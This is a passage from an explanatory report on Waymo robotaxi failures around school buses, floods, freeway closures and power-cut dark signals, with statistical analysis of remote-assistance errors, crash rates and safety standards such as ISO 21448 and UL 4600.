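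But these frames show seven buses, and the district has 519. If an unusual arrangement of lights caused the missed signals, the session helps only if one of the seven buses had that arrangement. To measure how well the training carried over to other buses, engineers would have to keep every frame of some buses out of training, as with whole drives in the pedestrian example. With five buses for training and two for testing, the result would depend heavily on which two they chose.

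The range of lighting is also limited. In December, the hours named in the district's letter include darkness, sunrise and sunset, and four consecutive hours cannot cover all of these, let alone rain or fog. A car park also lacks much of what makes the decision difficult on a road, such as lorries hiding the stop arm, children stepping out from in front of the bus, and impatient drivers passing it. Staff could imitate some of these conditions, but the published descriptions do not mention them doing so.

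Better images of lights would help if perception missed the signals or was unsure of them. The recall report describes a different fault, in which the software recognised the bus and then decided to move, and better images alone would not correct that. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests it suspected a perception fault too, although it may just have wanted more varied data.

Hafezizadeh found it unfortunate that "another two or three violations" followed the session. Those violations are weak evidence about whether the recordings were useful, because engineers have to label new data, retrain the model, test it and release it before any car can benefit. In January, Waymo was still "reviewing these learnings".

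### A wrong answer from Michigan

A driverless car can request help from remote assistance staff when its software is uncertain. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case where this help made things worse.

On 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph speed limit. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A Waymo car with nobody in it, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

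Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The weather and light were normal, and the car had already stopped as the law requires. The known error was the worker's wrong answer. The question suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals or required confirmation before it could move, but the NTSB does not explain which, or why the worker answered wrongly. The pictures may have been poor, or the worker may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

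How much weight the software should give to such an answer can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose it puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and remote staff answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

A car that drives on after such answers would illegally pass a bus about one time in six, even if staff are nearly always right. A second "no" from somebody who errs independently would reduce the probability to about 0.4%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. Staff also mostly receive cases that are difficult for the software, so they may be less accurate here than on ordinary pictures. Waiting until the bus folds in its arm usually delays the car by less than a minute, which is a good reason to wait unless the evidence is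 very strong.

On 3 December 2025, before this event, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria under which either the software or a remote worker could decide to proceed.

The 12 January event doesn't show that the November repair failed, because the repair was for a different situation, in which a car moves to avoid impeding a bus. The NTSB mentions another event that happened two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not described how it happened. It is still investigating both events and has not determined a probable cause.

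### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy's date, 17 November 2025. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

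The public counts do not show that most incidents came after the repair. At most six of Austin's 25 tickets did. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, and even if all of those came after the repair, the total would be 12 out of 31. NHTSA must have counted other incidents, left some of these out, or both. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, the opening summary lists eight citations from Austin and treats the total as confidential.

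Most of the incidents could also have come after the repair even if it greatly reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and NHTSA opened the query almost 51 weeks after that. If there were, for example, 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6. NHTSA may have stopped counting before November, which would make the later period shorter and its rate higher. In any case, cars continued to pass stopped buses after Waymo considered the problem fixed.

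Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is consistent with the slowdown in Austin, but an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of incidents would be. The period includes the summer holidays, many districts may lack cameras like Austin's, and Waymo's first known incident did not lead to a citation.

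To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses for each software version and the cause of each violation. If cars with the repair still moved because their software calculated that they were impeding a bus, the repair failed. If they moved because they missed the signals or received a wrong answer from remote staff, the repair may have worked as designed but left other causes in place. By mid-November, NHTSA had not announced a result.

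## Waymo on flooded roads, closed ramps and streets without working signals

Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads during the hours when school buses run, but in other conditions it has limited where or when its cars drive while engineers worked on the software. Such restrictions narrow the operational design domain. Waymo suspended service in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights, and used restrictions in 2026 to deal with flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

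A restriction leaves the car's models as they were. The number of failures to expect over a period is

failures = E × q,

where E is the number of times the fleet meets the condition and q is the probability that a car handles it badly. Better training and better rules lower q, while a restriction lowers E. If a fleet meets 100 flooded roads a year and mishandles one in five, it has 20 failures. A restriction that avoids 90 of those roads leaves two failures, provided q stays the same. It may well rise, because the floods that slip past a forecast tend to be the sudden ones.

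### A car that slowed for the water and drove on

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car got stuck in high water at a junction in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, floodwater swept another empty car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

Waymo described the second event in a defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. The road had a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's definition of the defect, the software may slow for such water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

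The car therefore recognised the water well enough to react to it. Waymo's description suggests that the software was set to continue at a lower speed, rather than that it tried to stop and couldn't do so in time. The car may still have recognised the water too late to stop, as Waymo has not published the distance at which the car detected it. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop.

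The software may also have misjudged the depth, and a lack of training data could have contributed. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers 9 square metres begins to float when the water reaches about 25 cm above its floor, if none leaks in. The surface can look similar at safe and dangerous depths. Ordinary driving produces many recordings of puddles that a car crossed without trouble and hardly any of deep floods, so a model trained on them could tend to judge deep water passable. The filing does not mention training data, so this is only a possibility.

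A faulty decision rule could produce the same result even if the software estimated the depth sensibly. Suppose the software gives a 2% probability that the water is too deep, and engineers rate driving into deep water as 1,000 times as bad as stopping on a quiet street. The car should then stop whenever the probability exceeds 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Stopping in the lane on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the engineers might rate it as 50 times as bad as stopping on the quiet street. That would raise the threshold to 50/1,000, or 5%. At 2%, the car would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road. Waymo has not explained why the defect is limited to faster roads, but a rule of this form would account for it.

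### Weather limits, map changes and a storm without an alert

On the day the car was swept away, Waymo restricted its fleet to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It used controls linked to the weather and changes to the cars' maps, which might, for instance, close a low creek crossing. Neither step requires new training, so both could take effect within hours.

The restriction failed a month later in Atlanta. More than 2 inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring uses such alerts as one of several inputs. Waymo did not yet have a final fix for the car's software.

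Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that it drove onto the road and got stuck. The two accounts can both be correct if the car stopped in the water. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in another Waymo car, said it got past one pool and then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected. Her account resembles the defect in the recall, though she did not describe the pool as very deep.

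Waymo later told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. But the company suspended service in six southern cities because of floods and forecasts of more rain, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week in about ten cities. If trips were spread evenly among them, a one-day pause in six cities would cancel about 43,000 trips. The true figure was probably lower, because older markets such as Phoenix and San Francisco are likely to be busier.

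In San Francisco, flooding on 18 November 2026 led to the opposite error. One car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Stopping before deep water protects the car and anyone inside it, but a car that stops in the only open lane also holds up ambulances and fire engines. To avoid both errors, the software would have to judge depth better or find somewhere to wait out of traffic.

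Waymo knew this storm was coming and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., when streets were already under water. For the next storm, Waymo discussed the forecast with the mayor for several days and stopped service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

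These repeated pauses suggest that Waymo is still relying on the interim measure in place of a permanent repair. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report has appeared publicly.

### Past the closure signs

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, and in that case the company lifted its restriction after a software repair. The table draws on Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later dates come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, and from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

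| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
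| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions for freeway driving |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed lane |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bans driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
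| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

Waymo left the cause field blank in this filing too, but it gave a reason in its description of the defect. A car may enter a construction zone because the software wrongly prioritises avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" fails to recognise the zone. It is unclear from this wording which of the two faults affected which car.

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. This could happen if the training data had too few images of such signs, or if the software detected a sign at the roadside but did not connect it with the ramp ahead. In the Bay Area, wrong priorities may have contributed. If a lorry is stopped in a car's lane and the software ranks it as a greater danger than the cones beside it, the car may steer through a gap between the cones even though the software has identified every one. Training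 on more pictures of cones would not change that decision. The school bus recall described a similar fault, in which a car recognised the bus but gave priority to another requirement.

The warning was also inadequate in Phoenix. Those closures had been planned, so Waymo could in principle have removed the ramps from its maps before any car set out. It later introduced measures to identify planned zones better. An operating restriction works well for a planned closure, because the place and time are known, but it does little when a crew has just put out cones after a crash.

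The June software addressed both possible faults. It recognized construction zones better, ranked them higher among freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. The last change limits the harm if the other two fail. It applies to cases like that of Elliot Slade, a passenger who told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May, despite signs and flashing lights.

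Waymo began letting cars back onto freeways nine days after the update started. The filing does not give the number of closures on which engineers tested the new software. By the same calculation as for the school buses, they would need about 1,500 closures without a wrong entry to rule out an error rate of one in 500 with 95% confidence.

The entries in October and November show that the repair was incomplete, but not whether it lowered the failure rate. Waymo expanded its service area in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have met many more closures than in spring. Comparing the failure rates fairly would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Without waiting for that comparison, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working,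 although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

The restriction of 6 November was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later cars entered another closure. Such a restriction works only if Waymo knows which lanes are closed, whereas it can enforce a ban on all freeways with just a map. Waymo chose that cruder limit after the California ban, when it halted driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well. Trips that avoid freeways can take longer and cost riders more. As of 20 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

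### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of that day, says the software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals this way. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff, and the power cut caused a surge in these requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

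The software recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, so this account gives no evidence of missing training data. The problem was the rule for requesting help, which engineers had designed for a smaller fleet whose cars rarely needed help at the same time.

A check makes sense when power cuts are rare. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the software fails to see the light of a working signal once in 2,000 times. If it sees no light, the probability that the signal is really dark is

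0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0005) ≈ 17%.

Five times out of six, the signal is working and may be red, so a second opinion is valuable if the staff answer correctly. A few weeks later, they answered incorrectly in a case involving a school bus in Austin. If half the signals in a district are dark, the same calculation gives a 99.95% chance that the signal is dark, and asking is nearly pointless. This is label shift, as in the pedestrian detector's move from suburb to city.

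Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals with less hesitation. If that information still marks a district as dark after the power returns, a car that fails to see a red light may treat the signal as dark, stop, and then drive through.

### How a rare condition reaches every car at once

A condition that each car rarely meets can still affect much of the fleet at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of meeting a dark traffic signal in any given hour. If the signals fail separately, from causes such as a faulty bulb or a damaged cable, about one car an hour meets one. Ten or more cars would do so in the same hour only about once in a thousand years.

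If all the dark signals come from citywide power cuts, with one such hour in every 1,000, each car still has a 0.1% chance in any hour and the average is still one car an hour. But no car needs help in 999 of those hours, and all 1,000 may need it in the remaining one. A company that plans its staffing from the average, or from the record of a single car, will not anticipate this surge. Storms and large roadworks can also affect many cars at once, and shared software adds to the problem because every car responds to the condition with the same request.

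### A hypothetical queue

The following figures are invented. A power cut covers an area with 300 Waymo cars. Each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one signal in four. Five workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer ten a minute.

At first, the cars reach 60 dark signals a minute and send 15 requests. Staff answer ten, and five more cars join the queue. A waiting car does not reach any more signals, so the flow of requests falls as the queue grows. If W is the number of cars waiting, the moving cars send (300 − W)/20 requests a minute, and the queue grows by

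(300 − W)/20 − 10 = 5 − W/20

cars a minute. Starting from an empty queue, W after t minutes is 100 · (1 − e^(−t/20)).

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 3.9 minutes |
| 20 | 63 | 6.3 minutes |
| 30 | 78 | 7.8 minutes |
| 60 | 95 | 9.5 minutes |

The queue levels off at 100 cars, a third of the fleet, only because so many cars have already stopped. Each car waits at a junction for about ten minutes.

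Waymo could prevent this queue if cars sent requests at one signal in six instead of one in four, which would cut requests to ten a minute and let staff keep up. Eight workers could also keep up, but on an ordinary day with one request a minute they would be busy only 6% of the time. Taking 100 cars off the road before the queue forms would also cut requests to ten a minute. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually suspended service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

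A real queue can be worse than this calculation suggests. According to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival does not help a car stuck behind another that is still waiting. The analysis attributes the difficulty to treating each car as independent. If the cars shared information, they would also send fewer requests, since a few confirmed dark signals in one district are enough to alert every other car there to a power cut.

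### What restrictions can cover

A restriction has to be triggered before the car reaches the condition it is meant to avoid. Forecasts gave Waymo days to prepare for the November storms in San Francisco, but the Atlanta flood came before the alert, and the power cut came without warning. A runtime monitor in the car can sometimes trigger the restriction, but a car that first detects deep water at the water's edge has little room to respond.

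The choice of trigger also affects how many pauses are unnecessary and how many floods catch cars on the road. If Waymo suspends service whenever forecasters give a 20% chance of flooding, and their forecasts are well calibrated, about four out of five pauses at that level will be unnecessary. If it waits for 80%, only about one in five at that level will be, but its cars will be on the road for every flood that forecasters thought less likely. Sending all the cars home at once also has a drawback, because each needs a safe route or a place to park while conditions are getting worse.

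Restrictions can also prolong the problem. Cars that avoid floods and roadworks record few examples of either, so the next training set may lack them too. Engineers then have to collect examples deliberately, using staged scenes, simulation or human drivers. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who could stop a car from turning into a coned-off area while it records such scenes.

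A list of restrictions covers only the conditions that someone has added to it. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway, and such slowdowns have no published timetable. In May, another car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, drove on and hit another vehicle. The software had stopped applying the officer's order while the officer was hidden, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded its earlier observations. Waymo issued a recall for this fault on the same day as the new freeway recall, and each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

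After the May storm, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a road flooded by a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. The company did not answer that question.

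## What road mileage and safety standards can show about unfamiliar conditions

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. During that period, some of the cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway ramps. The average crash rate can be low despite such failures because a condition that makes up a tiny share of the miles has almost no effect on the average.

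### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes its crash rates and updates them regularly. The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

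The last row rests on about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly, but it does not adjust the other two rows for underreporting.

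Waymo also weights the human benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. For a fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.2. The fog calculation used the same importance weighting for weather.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divides the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In the June 2026 data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. The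 reduction in rear-end collisions was much smaller, with 88 compared with a predicted 169.

Peer reviewers can judge a study's method but not its raw data. The crash reports are public because a federal order requires companies to file them, but the mileage comes only from Waymo.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements are subjective and the mileage figure still comes from Waymo, but the researchers counted doubtful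 cases against the cars.

The two comparisons use very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark is weighted toward the busiest parts of the city. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but would be about 64% below a benchmark of 1.9.

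*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo took part in that study too. The comparison with recent cars is evidence against a criticism reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Some critics say that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

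The injury rate is also lower because nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

### What goes into the average

The evidence shows that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than local human drivers over those 271 million miles. This result applies to the streets they drove on and the software they used at the time. Like the detector's average error in the fog calculation, the overall crash rate depends on the mix of conditions, so it changes if the fleet moves into new ones. It also changes if new software alters how the cars handle familiar conditions.

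Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because separating them would make each estimate less precise. It had reported 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so over a third of the present total has been added since then. If the injury crash rate had been 0.6 per million miles until then and had doubled to 1.2 in 2026, the pooled rate would be about 0.8, still 79% below the benchmark, and someone who saw only that rate would not notice the increase. There is no sign that this happened, and an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate is falling.

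The cities in the record have hardly any snow. If Waymo expanded until 10% of its miles were on snow, and had 10 injury crashes per million miles on snow, its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.6 per million miles. That would still be less than half the present human benchmark, even though its cars would have 15 times as many injury crashes per mile on snow as elsewhere. The benchmark would also have to change, since people drive worse on snow too.

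Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls hardly appear in these rates. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury or airbag counts. The benchmark comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways.

Other companies report crashes but seldom mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate even an average crash rate for them. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system of data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company but cannot show how often any of them crash.

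### How much a record without crashes proves

Suppose a fleet drives m miles without a certain kind of crash. If these crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing none as

e^(−λm).

The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate λ is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−λm) = 0.05, where m is the number of miles driven, gives λ = ln(20)/m, or about 3/m.

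Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three cities, and lists a 100% reduction for each. The bounds on those reductions show how much the evidence differs between the cities.

| City | Miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.347 | 0.22 |

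The limit is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many test miles would demonstrate a low rate of deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles,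 although *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that estimate for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Waymo has since collected enough evidence about injuries by running a commercial service, but not about deaths, even though its total is now close to 275 million miles. It counts deaths as serious injuries and says it still has too few miles to report a separate result for them. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none a third of the time.

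Measuring safety in a rare condition takes far more driving. If 0.01% of a fleet's 100 million miles are through deep standing water, only 10,000 miles provide evidence about that condition. With no injury crashes in those miles, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is 3/10,000 per mile, or 300 per million miles, which is 80 times the overall human benchmark. A true rate that high would add only 0.03 to the fleet's average of 0.67 crashes per million miles, which is less than that average's margin of error of about 0.1.

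To bring the limit for this condition down to the human injury benchmark of 3.77, the cars would need to drive about 800,000 miles in deep water without an injury crash, which would take about 8 billion miles of driving in total. To bring it down to the human death rate, they would need 2.75 trillion miles in total, almost as much as all Americans drive in a year. These figures are optimistic because they treat each mile as independent evidence about floods, and 10,000 miles recorded in two storms are not independent.

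This reasoning ignores everything engineers knew about the car before it drove. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier evidence. Suppose tests have led engineers to believe there is an 80% chance that a car causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 20% chance that it causes 2. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule lowers that 20% to 4%.

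For a condition that makes up 0.01% of the same miles, the corresponding doubt stays at 20%, because 10,000 miles without a death are almost equally likely at either rate. Nearly all the confidence about that condition has to come from evidence other than ordinary mileage, such as staged tests, simulation or an analysis of the design.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's model of cause and effect to neural networks. In its example, a car meets an unfamiliar kind of sign that requires it to stop. The network had no similar signs in its training data, so it fails to recognise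 this one, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, no harm follows.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and varied road tests. The aim is to shrink the group of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not give one number for acceptable risk, so the developer has to set a criterion and defend it.

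A scenario can move to a different group even when nothing on the road changes. Stopping for a school bus was presumably a known scenario at Waymo, but it became hazardous with the August 2025 software release, before anyone at the company noticed.

How well the search works depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. Two cars might each meet one unhandled hazard per million miles. The first faces ten kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 271 million miles, its engineers have almost certainly seen all ten and can fix how the car handles them. The second faces a thousand kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. After the same distance, the chance that it has not yet met a given kind is e^(−0.271), or 76%, so its engineers have seen only about 240 of the thousand. Even if they fix how the car handles all of those, about three quarters of the original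 risk remains. Abrecht and colleagues warn about such "heavy tails", in which rare events are too numerous to neglect.

ISO 21448 was not written specifically for machine learning, but ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the AI components of road vehicles and the data used to develop them. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, instead requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim that the vehicle is safe. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University played a leading part in writing UL 4600.

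| Standard | Evidence on data | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Tests that cover known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones | Monitoring that checks the estimated risk and finds new hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for each dataset, with checks of its coverage, labels and known gaps | Monitoring of AI components after release, and control of changes to data and models |
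| UL 4600 | An argument that the training and test data suit the intended conditions, including rare ones | Indicators that reveal when a claim in the safety case is false |

The right-hand column matters because roads change after training ends. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack, so a detector will generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The planner may then predict that someone travelling at 25 km/h will move at walking pace. Checking the original dataset before scooters appeared could not have revealed this problem, but monitoring the system in use could.

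Under UL 4600, a company might claim that its cars always stay stopped for a school bus until the stop arm folds in. One recorded violation disproves the claim, even if nobody is hurt and the average crash rate does not change. Tracking violations therefore reveals a fault far sooner than crash statistics do, provided the company's monitoring recognises the violation.

A company can follow all three standards and still put an unsafe car on the road. An assessor can check whether the dataset matches its specification, but the specification may omit a condition that nobody thought of. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every relevant property of the world where a car drives, and conclude that a gap between the data and the road will always remain. Compliance also does not measure a crash rate. Engineers can estimate the risk from unknown scenarios only by making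 assumptions about scenarios they have never observed.

### Is a lower average enough?

Supporters of deployment can point to 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. If Waymo had waited until it could prove its cars safe in every rare condition, most of those crashes would probably have happened, assuming that its trips replaced human driving. New drivers are not required to prove how they would handle a flooded road. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, objects in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

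The arithmetic supports this position even when the rare failures are severe. If a condition makes up 0.01% of miles and the cars crash in it 100 times as often as the human average, it adds about 0.04 injury crashes per million miles, while the fleet's advantage over human drivers is 3.1 per million miles. Robotaxis could also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues say might reduce or reverse the benefit. But at current rates, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

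Those who want a separate safety argument for each condition can accept all these figures but object that the benefit and the risk may fall on different people. Passengers and other drivers across a city gain from fewer collisions at junctions, while children getting off a bus or workers in a closed lane bear the risk of a specific fault. According to Infobae, Koopman told reporters that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. The average also describes past driving, and a company can change the software in thousands of cars within days.

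The human average is a low standard because it includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, as Streetsblog USA complains in *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Waymo made a similar point in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it wrote that it wanted a benchmark based on how a normally safe driver behaves. It has since compared its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. In Waymo's simulations of fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

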